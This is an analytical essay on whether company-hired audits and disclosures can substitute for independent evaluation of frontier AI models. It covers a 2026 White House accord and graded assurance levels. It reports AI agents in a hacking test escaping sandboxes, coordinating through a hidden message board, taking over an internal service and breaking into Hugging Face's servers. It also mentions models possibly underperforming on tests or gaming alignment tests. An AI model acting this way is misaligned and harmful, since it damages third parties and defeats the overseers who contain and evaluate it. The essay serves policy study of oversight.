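# Can company-commissioned audits and technical disclosures replace external evaluation of AI models?

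## Who checks an AI model, and what makes a check external

Companies that build large AI models test them before and after release. They check how often a model answers correctly, how well it writes software, and whether it could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Company staff do most of this testing. The company then publishes a report on some of it, may hire an outside firm to examine some of it, and may let researchers or government agencies try the model.

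The question of how far outsiders should rely on checks that AI companies arrange themselves became political in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters story, also cites a September poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. As part of the response in Washington, six companies promised to hire auditors. Comparing such audits with other kinds of checks helps show what that promise is worth.

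The first check is internal testing, which a company's own staff carry out, usually under a safety framework. This framework is the company's written rules for testing its models against risk thresholds and deciding on safeguards and release. A threshold might be the point at which a model gives real help to a beginner trying to make a pathogen. As part of internal testing, staff stress-test, or red-team, the models by deliberately trying to make them fail or cause harm, so that the company finds weaknesses before others do.

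Disclosure is a company's public account of its testing and safety work. When it releases a new model, it publishes a system card, which is a technical report on the tests, the results and the safeguards. Some companies also publish a periodic report on the overall risk from their models and practices. Outsiders can examine these documents, which are not themselves tests, only as far as the detail the company included allows.

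In a commissioned audit, the company chooses and hires an outside body to do the checking, on terms the company agrees to. External evaluation is testing by people outside the company who control the method, the conclusions and their publication. Research groups, nonprofits and government institutes do this testing, with varying independence and very different amounts of access.

### One model from training to release

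Suppose a company is training a model called Heron. Every few weeks, its testers run the unfinished model through the tests in the company's safety framework. In one test, Heron has to break into a practice network. The result depends partly on how hard the testers try. A model that fails with a plain instruction may succeed once it has software tools, several attempts or some further training. Getting a model to show its full ability in a test is called elicitation. If testers do it badly, a dangerous model can look harmless.

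Suppose Heron crosses the framework's threshold for hacking. Under its own rules, the company must add safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests, before it releases the model. Meanwhile, its engineers have already begun using Heron to write code on the company's own systems, but nobody outside the company can test the model at this stage without its permission.

A month before the planned release, the company hires an audit firm. The contract gives the firm two weeks and covers only the hacking filters. The company may also offer early access to a nonprofit or a government. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order created a voluntary process in which companies can show their most cyber-capable models to national security agencies during a 30-day window. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the government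 gained no authority to approve or block a launch.

The company publishes the system card on release day. From then on, anyone with an account has black-box access, meaning they can only send Heron inputs and read its outputs. A university group can now design its own tests and publish what it likes without asking permission, but the public is already using the model. The group still lacks white-box access, which is access to the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers set during training) and its internal activity. A company that keeps its weights private decides who gets that access. Heron appears again some months later in the company's next risk report.

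| Kind of check | Who picks the evaluator? | Who pays? | What does the evaluator see? | Who controls publication? | Who can delay release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | The company | The company | Potentially everything, including unfinished versions | The company | The company |
| Published disclosure | Nobody; company staff write it | The company | Readers see what the company includes | The company | The company; readers usually get it with the model |
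| Commissioned audit | The company | The company, as a rule | What the contract allows | Whoever the contract names, often the company | The company; the auditor can advise |
| External evaluation | The evaluator itself, or a government; the company may still choose who gets early access | Donors, research funders or taxpayers, as a rule | Anything from black-box access to access like an employee's | The evaluator, sometimes subject to the company's right to remove information | The company, unless a law gives a government that power |

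The last column hardly varies, because outside evaluators of either sort can usually affect a release only by persuading or embarrassing the company. They differ in the other four columns, and real arrangements often combine features from more than one row. For example, a nonprofit that tests Heron for free but has to submit its draft for approval is closer to a commissioned auditor than one would expect of a charity. A paid firm that picks its own tests and may publish without approval is closer to an external evaluator.

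### What "independent auditor" can mean

Both of those bodies could call themselves independent auditors, as could many others. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report. If the firm also helped to design the safeguards it tested, its objectivity is in doubt. If the major risks lay outside the scope, customers may mistake a limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells accredited audits, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules about who may perform them. But her example does not depend on her authority, because the word "independent" does not rule out the arrangement she describes.

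No professional standard rules it out yet, either. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit of this kind involves. One proposal would at least grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, according to how much confidence their conclusions deserve. If Heron passed an AAL-1 audit, readers would then know that this wasn't equivalent to passing at AAL-4.

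These arrangements cannot be ranked on a single scale of independence, because an evaluator with more control over what it publishes may have less access. The university group controls every word it publishes about Heron but sees almost nothing of how the company built the model. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company with access like that of an employee. Such an evaluator may see nearly everything but still publish under a redaction right, which is the company's contractual right to remove information from an evaluator's published report. Access also covers more than the model. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, thinks that auditors need above all to talk to people, and that even a million documents can be useless to them.

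Whether a hired audit can replace an external evaluation depends much less on what the auditor is called than on who chose the tests, what the testers could see, and who decided which findings to publish.

### Adding evidence, verifying a statement, replacing a check

People who argue about audits tend to conflate three claims: that a check adds evidence, that it verifies something the company has stated, and that it can replace another check. Each claim needs different support.

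The company writes in Heron's system card that the filters stopped 990 of 1,000 attempts to get hacking help from the model. The audit firm goes through the logs, reruns the attempts and gets the same figure, which verifies the statement. Then the university group tries 1,000 attacks of a kind the company had not thought of, and 300 succeed. The company's statement is still true, but the university group has found something important to anyone deciding whether to rely on the filters, which rechecking the original figure would not have revealed.

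Financial auditing, which people often hold up as the model for AI, is mostly verification, in which an auditor reviews claims that management has already certified. *Financial assurance*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes the steps. A standard-setting body writes guidelines for assessing a business's financial disclosures, and an independent certified professional judges the business against them. Verification works tolerably well where there is an agreed list of what management must disclose. That list is much less settled for AI models, and a company can pass a verification audit by making only modest or vague claims.

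Replacement is the most demanding of the three claims. An audit can replace an external evaluation only if, once the audit is done, the evaluation would add nothing that could change a decision. Showing that one check is much better than another does not show that it can replace it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that Heron has ten serious flaws. The company's staff find seven. An outside group with less time and less access finds four, three of which the staff also found. Neither check could have replaced the other, because the outside group found one flaw that the staff missed, and the staff found four that the outside group missed.

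Whether an audit can replace an external evaluation also depends on who receives the findings. An audit might uncover all the same flaws as an external evaluation but report them only to the company. That may well be enough for the company's engineers, but not for a hospital deciding whether to buy Heron, because the hospital never sees the findings and has only the company's word that anyone checked the model.

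### Accuracy and safety

Most of the public argument about auditors concerns safety, but the same questions arise about accuracy. A company makes an accuracy claim when it says how often its model is correct, for example that Heron answers 92% of a set of medical questions correctly or invents a reference in only one summary out of a hundred. It makes a safety claim when it says how low the model's risks are. An accurate model can be unsafe. For example, a model that gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent is more dangerous than one that gets the chemistry wrong.

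The two kinds of claim also need different evidence. After release, anyone with an account and a new set of medical questions can roughly check the 92% figure. Safety claims often concern rare events or determined attackers, and sometimes what the model does inside the company, which a tester with black-box access cannot observe.

A company's incentives also depend on what it is testing. When it measures Heron's accuracy, it wants the model to perform at its best, since a high score helps to sell it, and so it may have chosen flattering questions. When the same company measures Heron's skill at hacking, a high score means more safeguards and perhaps a later release, so if the score is low, the testers may not have tried hard enough. An outside evaluator can be useful in both cases, but would check whether the accuracy score is too high and whether the hacking score is too low.

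### The arrangement in force in the United States

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. The rest of the accord's title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities", according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company is called xAI in reports from September and SpaceX in those from December.

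The document runs to two pages. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four points, which apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable ones:

1. The company runs internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and the company should ensure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
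2. An internal team checks that the controls are operating as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this, receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

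The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI is entirely voluntary, and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. The phrase "morally binding" is Trump's. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord in many ways as a path toward a standard for self-regulation but finds that it leaves other questions open. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "police yourselves" and points out that the accord also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start".

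The September text contained no dates. Deadlines came on 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The news site Semafor reported them that day in a story that still calls the accord "nonbinding", quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The White House then published the commitments, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The companies also "will aim to" have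 an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement reproduced in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

As Stan observes, the auditors have no set date for finishing their work. A company that signs a contract on 31 December has met the deadline, whatever happens to the audit afterwards. The order of the dates is also odd, because the auditors must be hired a month before the minimum standards are due for the controls they are supposed to assess. Those standards are also internal.

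Even the auditors' job is unclear. Mascellino says they assess whether a company's controls are working, which is verification. In the December statement, they "monitor model safety", which might mean testing the models themselves. The Straits Times describes them as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended. An auditor could do any one of these thoroughly without doing the other two. None of the four points deals directly with how often a model's answers are right.

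The accord provides for what the table calls commissioned audits. The company picks and hires the auditor, whose reports go to a committee of the company's own board. Desai complains that the accord leaves undefined who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, and how to handle conflicts of interest. Mascellino lists no duty to publish the auditor's findings and no power for the auditor to hold back a release. A signatory would comply with the accord whether it went further and gave its auditor free choice of tests, deep access and the right to publish, or hired the firm in Desai's example.

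## The case that internal controls, hired auditors and disclosure are enough

The White House accord leaves AI companies to check themselves, with help from auditors they hire. Defenders of this arrangement hold different positions. President Trump goes furthest. Duball reports that he praised the "tremendous self-policing" among developers and said it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. He expects the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misuse the models. House Speaker Mike Johnson instead gave a reason for not legislating, saying that technology had already helped make a House task force's ideas "obsolete".

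The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, is more careful. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) argues that outside assessment complements a company's internal safety processes and governance but does not replace them. That is easy to accept, but it doesn't show that internal processes and governance can replace outside assessment.

The companies also see some value in outside testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives several reasons for using them, including that they guard against "self-confirmation" and blind spots.

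The strongest case for relying on company-controlled checks combines safeguards that different people defend. It holds that if a company follows a written safety framework, employs auditors who answer to its board, hires outside experts to confirm the work, and faces heavy penalties for lying about the results, an evaluation it does not control would rarely find anything that changed a decision.

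### From threshold to release

The Forum describes safety frameworks as a process in two stages, both of which a company's internal teams carry out. They first assess what the model can do, and then whether the safeguards are good enough. For Heron, the imaginary model, and the risk of biological weapons, the steps would run like this:

1. The company sets a capability threshold. Heron crosses it if it would substantially help a beginner to make a biological weapon.
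2. Staff assess Heron's capability. They can't ask a beginner to build a weapon, so they ask experts where amateurs usually get stuck and write laboratory questions about those steps. They also test a version of Heron that does not refuse harmful requests, because refusals would hide what the model knows.
3. If Heron crosses the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse and filtering its answers.
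4. Staff assess the safeguards, partly by attacking them.
5. Someone with authority judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
6. The company releases Heron, restricts who can use it, or holds it back and returns to the third step.

A mistake in the second step is especially serious. If the laboratory questions are badly chosen and Heron falls just short of the threshold, the company never has to apply the safeguards under the framework. The fifth step has no formula. According to the Frontier Model Forum, what counts as acceptable depends on how the company will deploy the model and on the wider risks at the time. A framework makes the company's reasoning more orderly, but the company still writes the threshold, runs the test and decides how much risk to accept.

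### Auditors who answer to the board

A team that has spent months on Heron's safeguards is badly placed to judge them. Large companies in other industries handle this problem with an internal audit function, a group that checks the company's controls and reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how one could work at an AI developer. A chief audit executive would propose a plan of audits, usually for the next twelve months, and the board would approve it. The auditors would have access to any internal information they need, including staff interviews, incident records, code and logs.

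Hired auditors can inspect three levels of the company. At the model level, they ask whether the tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model really does. At the system level, they check who can access an unreleased model, whether the logs record what matters, and whether anyone acts on alarms. At the governance level, they examine who may approve a release and how warnings reach the board. Auditing only one level can mislead. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, but attackers still got in through known flaws that it had failed to patch.

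A company can staff its internal audit function with employees, an outside firm or a mix of the two. Employees know the systems, can follow a repair over months and keep secrets within the company, but outsiders may not trust them to criticise their employer. In a shared arrangement, the chief audit executive is an employee who brings in specialists for particular audits. The company can withhold its most sensitive material from the specialists, but they then have to rely on employees' answers. An outside firm starts quickly and looks independent, but the company has to share the most secrets with it, and the firm may have consulting work to sell. The British bank Monzo had an outsourced function in 2018, then moved to a shared one and had a largely in-house one by 2024. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief who can call on outsiders.

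An outsourced internal audit comes close to the commissioned audit that the accord requires, but it should have broader access and a plan that the board approves. A firm with a two-week contract to check some filters would have neither.

This is the most attractive part of the case for internal checks, but in late 2025 it was mostly a proposal. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at AI developers, whether internal or external, went beyond narrow technical claims to cover governance or whether companies followed their own safety frameworks. They also present internal audit as an addition to external evaluation.

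### Why keep the checking close to the company

The first argument is that insiders know the system best. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it needed to know whether a malicious user could retrain the model to be dangerous in biology or hacking. Its staff tested this by retraining the model themselves, which took equipment and skills that few organisations outside the major labs have. OpenAI then asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks instead of repeating the experiment. The assessors found gaps that were relevant to the release decision. OpenAI changed the retraining process in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations.

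A second consideration is that models change quickly. A company may change an unfinished model every week, and Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major releases at roughly 110 days. Even a rapid audit takes six to eight weeks, and eight weeks is about half that gap. An outsider who wants to repeat a test also needs a nearly identical version of the model, which the company may have replaced by then. This favours continuous checks inside the company but gives little support to hired auditors, who are also slow. Some important things change slowly enough for an outsider to check once a year, such as who has the power to stop a dangerous test, which is unlikely to change from week to week.

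Another argument for limiting outside access is the need to protect confidential information. The Forum would give assessors only the minimum information they need, and would protect training data and model weights. Commercial rivalry is part of the reason, but a detailed description of a safeguard can also help an attacker get around it, and someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without the company's filters. OpenAI has its assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The danger is real, but companies can reduce it without excluding anyone, for example by using secure rooms and time-limited access, which Gomez and colleagues discuss.

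Outside experts are also scarce. The Forum reports that few organisations can assess the most advanced models rigorously and securely, and that few people know both AI and a field such as biosecurity. If every model needed a full external evaluation, the few capable groups might spend their time on harmless ones. The Forum would focus external evaluation on models close to a threshold, which seems sensible. But scarcity is just as much a problem for commissioned audits, because the accord's six signatories will presumably hire from the same small pool.

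Finally, false statements cost companies money. A company that sells shares is accountable to its investors for what it tells them, and customers can leave or sue. Duball notes that Anthropic's prospectus for its first public share offering warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident. Such costs discourage lying but give companies little reason to disclose more than they must, because the safest statement legally is often a narrow one. The suit against OpenAI also concerns a break-in that had already happened.

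Most of these arguments are about safety. The Forum's report explicitly excludes evaluations of general performance, and much of its reasoning would not apply to them. Checking a released model's medical answers, for instance, doesn't expose the model's weights or instructions for making weapons. If company-controlled checks can replace external evaluation anywhere, it is most likely for unreleased models and dangerous abilities, where outsiders struggle to get any access.

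### What the Forum would have outsiders do

The Forum gives third-party assessors three functions. Confirmation means checking whether the company did its assessment properly and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. Robustness means testing the same safety claims by different methods. Supplementation means lending the company expertise or staff it lacks. A hired auditor could do all the confirmation and robustness work on suitable terms.

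| Work | What the assessor does | What the work can miss | Can a hired auditor do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation: replication | Reruns the company's tests | Risks that the tests never covered | Yes, with the same model version and full records |
| Confirmation: methodology review | Checks whether the tests measure what they should | Errors in how staff ran them | Yes |
| Confirmation: holistic review | Follows the reasoning from test results to the safety conclusion | Safeguards that work only on paper | Yes |
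| Robustness: open-ended assessment | Tests the model by methods of the assessor's own choosing | Whatever those methods overlook | Only if the contract leaves the choice to the auditor |
| Robustness: adversarial testing | Tries to defeat the safeguards as an attacker would | Attacks that the testers do not think of | Yes, if the contract allows realistic attacks |
| Supplementation | Designs tests for the company to use | Whether the company's claims are true, since checking them is not the aim | Yes, but it should not then audit its own tests |

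Hired auditors are well suited to confirmation, the function closest to what the accord calls for. The Forum's own cautions also matter most here. In a holistic review, the assessor reads documents that describe how a safeguard should operate, and may learn little about how it behaves under stress.

Robustness work is closer to external evaluation, and OpenAI has paid for, or offered to pay for, some of it. For GPT-5, outside groups applied their own methods to early versions of the model, some with the safeguards removed, and several groups could read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and it says that no payment depends on the result. A commissioned assessor can therefore choose its own methods, but the Forum's functions don't include a right for the assessor to tell the public what it found.

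### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report published with it.

The break-in happened during an OpenAI safety test that measured how well its models could hack. The test mainly involved a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Staff had reduced the safeguards so that the test would show the models' full ability, and ran the models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to contain their actions. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents kept working on these tasks, got out onto the internet and looked for answers elsewhere. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and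 downloaded four of its private code repositories.

In terms of the safety framework, all this took place in the second step, before anyone had to decide about release. OpenAI's staff had several earlier signs of trouble:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, through which agents that should have worked separately were sharing information. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission.
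- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to the hacking test and the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They took it offline and fixed the flaws they knew of. The tests resumed on 7 July.

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's staff connected the attack with their own agents only on 20 July, after another alarm, and told the public a day later.

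OpenAI concedes that some of its controls "needed to be strengthened" and that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to early signals. It shut down the research model, locked away its weights and promised closer monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also rewriting its safety framework, most of which dates from 2023. The company says its new measures are not simply a reaction to the breach.

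OpenAI's disclosure was better than a sceptic might have expected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) could cite the June alarm because OpenAI's own report described it. But some of the story came from other sources. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story of 29 September, describes emails in which two employees told top executives, months before the attack, that they worried nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said the company added no security measures.

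OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes all safety concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting them and has slowed some of its AI development, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the Times story by 杨 (2026). Five people told Reuters that staff had complained about security at OpenAI in general even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

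On the day the Times story appeared, Jensen Huang of Nvidia stood with Trump and said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". The case for internal controls depends on something like that being true. If the Times describes the emails accurately, there was a conflict at OpenAI, and the company put its schedule ahead of safety.

### Does the incident refute the case?

Defenders of internal controls can reasonably reply that one failure shows that a control needs repair, but doesn't show that outsiders would have caught the problem. OpenAI's technical report also states that the monitoring it already uses on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, OpenAI could make much of the repair simply by using that monitoring during tests too, which would not stop a model from showing what it can do.

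The point about outsiders is also largely right, given the access they had. Nobody with black-box access could have tested a model that existed only inside OpenAI, and an auditor hired to check the filters on a public product would not have examined that model. Even a rapid audit that began on 26 May, the day agents first got onto the internet, would have ended between 7 and 21 July, and the attack was over by 13 July. Hugging Face did catch the agents, but it was the victim of their attack.

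The reply is weaker in its claim that only one control was faulty. According to 杨's summary of the Times story, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed cases in which their own systems left a test environment and attacked other computers without the company's knowledge. Perhaps each company had a different faulty control, but that defence could be made equally well after every failure, so it doesn't help anyone decide when to stop trusting the controls.

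The failure also lay in how people responded to warnings. OpenAI's alarm worked on 27 June, and the people who investigated correctly identified the message board but let the test run on. The two employees had seen the gap in monitoring even earlier, and executives turned them down. A better alarm would not have changed either decision. An internal audit function might have, since its auditors report to a board that can overrule executives, and they examine how staff pass on warnings. This depends on employees being willing to talk to the auditors. In October 2026, three former employees told NPR that OpenAI had dismissed them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI denies this and says the three mishandled sensitive information.

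After the attack, OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse how the agents had behaved, and they published 91 pages of their own. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The sighting in late May, the alarm on 27 June and the discovery on 5 July all happened earlier. To judge OpenAI's decisions at those points, an outsider would have needed access to its staff and earlier records, and the freedom to ask why the tests continued.

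## The case for auditors with deep access inside the company

Some researchers want outsiders to have that kind of access routinely, before anything has gone wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest plan. Private auditors, whether businesses or charities, would see a company's secrets, check its safety claims against them and publish conclusions that everyone else could rely on. Not all of the paper's 48 listed authors endorse every part of it. Several work for organisations that would presumably do some of the auditing, including METR, the nonprofit that helped to analyse the attack on Hugging Face.

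Like the defenders of internal controls, Brundage and colleagues think the best evidence is inside the company, but they want outside auditors to read it too. These auditors would verify the company's statements and also judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice, so a company could not pass simply by claiming very little.

### Why more disclosure would not be enough

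Brundage and colleagues think companies couldn't give outsiders the evidence they need just by publishing it, because some of the evidence, such as the attacks that got past Heron's filters, ought to stay secret and much of the rest makes sense only to experts. A hospital could read every test log without noticing that Heron's hacking score was low because the testers had given it no software tools.

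They expect the problem to grow. Companies may keep their most dangerous models for internal use, where the public can't test them, and may publish less about their safeguards as more criminals and governments misuse AI. More capable models might also deliberately do badly on tests.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes a more basic weakness in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but he writes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) highlights this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

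Secrecy has drawbacks, however, even when an auditor can see what is withheld. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to game the test. In Cotra's view, the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. This is a serious objection to auditing a claim such as "Heron will not turn against its operators", but a much weaker one to auditing a claim that the filters block requests for hacking help, because an auditor can send such requests and count how many are blocked.

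Accuracy, which involves less secret information, is a small part of the plan. Brundage and colleagues list unreliable performance as a risk to audit only where it could do serious harm. When they checked their list against 300 recorded AI incidents, they set aside a case of invented citations in a machine-learning book as too minor. An auditor following their plan might examine Heron's 92% score on medical questions if hospitals relied on the model, but would probably ignore its made-up references.

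### Auditing the company as well as the model

An auditor can be right about everything she examined and still leave readers with the wrong impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, meaning that someone has treated one part as if it stood for the whole. They describe four ways it can happen, and Heron could suffer from all of them:

- The auditor tests the public version of Heron, while the company's engineers use another version with wider permissions and no filters.
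- The auditor tests the right version, but a week later someone loosens the filters because customers have complained about refusals.
- Heron refuses to write an attack when someone asks for it outright, but software that splits the job into twenty innocent-looking requests gets the same result.
- The filters are excellent, but the company guards the model's weights so badly that a thief could copy them and avoid the filters altogether.

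Something close to the first of these happened at OpenAI in July. An accurate audit of its public products would have missed the research model behind the attack.

Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that the lead auditor examine the company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. If a company can't account for a large share of its computing power, it may have trained an undisclosed model, or it may not know what its staff are doing. The auditor examines governance partly to judge how far to trust the other evidence. For example, a document on Heron's safety is weaker evidence if its writer's bonus depended on the release going ahead.

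This part of the argument seems right, and it counts against the narrow audits that a company would find easiest to buy. Acting on it would also make auditing much harder. An auditor can test a filter in an afternoon, but finding out whether staff feel free to delay a release takes interviews, time and some luck.

### Four levels of assurance

No auditor can check everything, so readers need to know what she didn't check. The AI Assurance Levels are meant to indicate this. In principle, an AAL-4 report could establish almost beyond doubt that a company's safeguards are terrible, so a high level isn't good news in itself.

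| Level | Typical length and rough cost | What the auditor takes on trust | Deliberate deception the auditor could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Most of what the company tells her | None |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Several months; $1 million or more | That her samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving her | Cherry-picked test results, but not long-running concealment |
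| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; several million dollars a year | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; several million dollars a year | That well-studied cryptography has no unknown flaws and nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat | Even small hidden training runs and secret versions without safeguards |

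Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost figures are rough guesses. The figures are small for companies of this size, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

An example makes the differences easier to see. Heron's system card states that the filters stopped 990 of 1,000 attempts to get hacking help. The plan gives auditors general methods, not a specific procedure for checking filters, but they would apply those methods to this claim roughly as follows.

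At **AAL-1**, the auditors examine one system. They can send inputs to several versions of Heron, read its written reasoning, and switch the filters on and off. The company also gives them an overview of its safeguards, an organisation chart and interviews with a few key staff. They would write their own hacking requests, keep them private, and send each one twice, once with the filters off to see whether Heron would give any useful help, and once with the filters on to see whether anything stops it. The test with the filters off matters because the company could reach 990 with requests that Heron was never able to answer. The auditors might report that in three weeks they found no ordinary request that got through, but they would be taking the company's word that customers use the same Heron with the same filters.

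**AAL-2.** The auditors now rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They see samples of the training and testing logs, records of past incidents, and the full safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. For Heron, they would rerun some of the company's 1,000 attempts and look for any that staff left out of the count. They would compare statistical patterns in the outputs of the audited and public models to check that they are the same. They would also ask engineers whether the release followed the checklist.

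Sampling limits what auditors can find. Suppose the company ran its tests in 50 batches and falsified the results of two. Auditors who rerun ten batches at random have a 64% chance of picking neither. Such a check is enough to discourage sloppiness, since sloppy work tends to show up in many places, but it would not deter a company that falsifies results carefully.

At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope by default. The auditors have white-box access to all its models, can follow internal messages about safety, and may examine any system or decision. They would find the unfiltered Heron that the engineers use and any special version for a government customer. Automatic monitoring would alert them when somebody loosened a filter. They would see from records of computing use whether the company had trained a second large model without telling them. A separate oversight body would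 receive their full reports and could inspect the audit itself.

At **AAL-4**, the auditors assume that the company may be trying hard to cheat. It might, for instance, tighten the filters whenever it recognises the auditors' requests and then doctor the logs. To rule this out, several independently selected teams would use logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, inspect buildings at short notice, take apart sample chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues call this level "treaty-grade" because they think the United States and China might need something like it to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

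When Brundage and colleagues wrote, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved. Their survey of the field, which ran to December 2025, found that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. The few with more access worked under confidential contracts, and they typically made a single assessment and didn't update it when the model changed. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach AAL-1. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of 2026.

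The two higher levels need tools that barely exist. An AAL-3 auditor would want cryptographic proof of how the company trained each model, and an AAL-4 auditor would want hardware that can prove what it has been running. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried secure chips that let an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but only on small systems that no customer uses. AAL-3 also requires several accredited auditors, and there is no accreditation scheme. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments start soon, but they call both dates uncertain.

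From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the company must pay the auditors. AAL-3 is also the first level at which auditors could catch most deliberate deception, so an audit that could do this is no longer a commissioned audit in the ordinary sense.

### Conclusions that expire

A finding about Heron's filters may be out of date within days. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so Heron's successor could easily come out before the auditors finish their report.

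Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to every finding and withdraw it automatically when a condition fails. Auditors might report that a result for Heron holds for a specific version, with specific filters and settings. They would also need to check some parts of the company more often than others. They might examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, add a review after a new release or a serious incident, and leave the model's everyday behaviour to automatic monitoring.

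It is sensible for an audit finding to expire when one of its conditions fails, but this works only if somebody notices the failure. An AAL-1 team will have finished its audit by then. If the company changes the filters without telling anyone, customers will keep relying on a finding that no longer holds. Expiry dates are therefore most useful at the levels with continuous monitoring, and those are the levels companies have the least experience with.

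### Evaluators who stay

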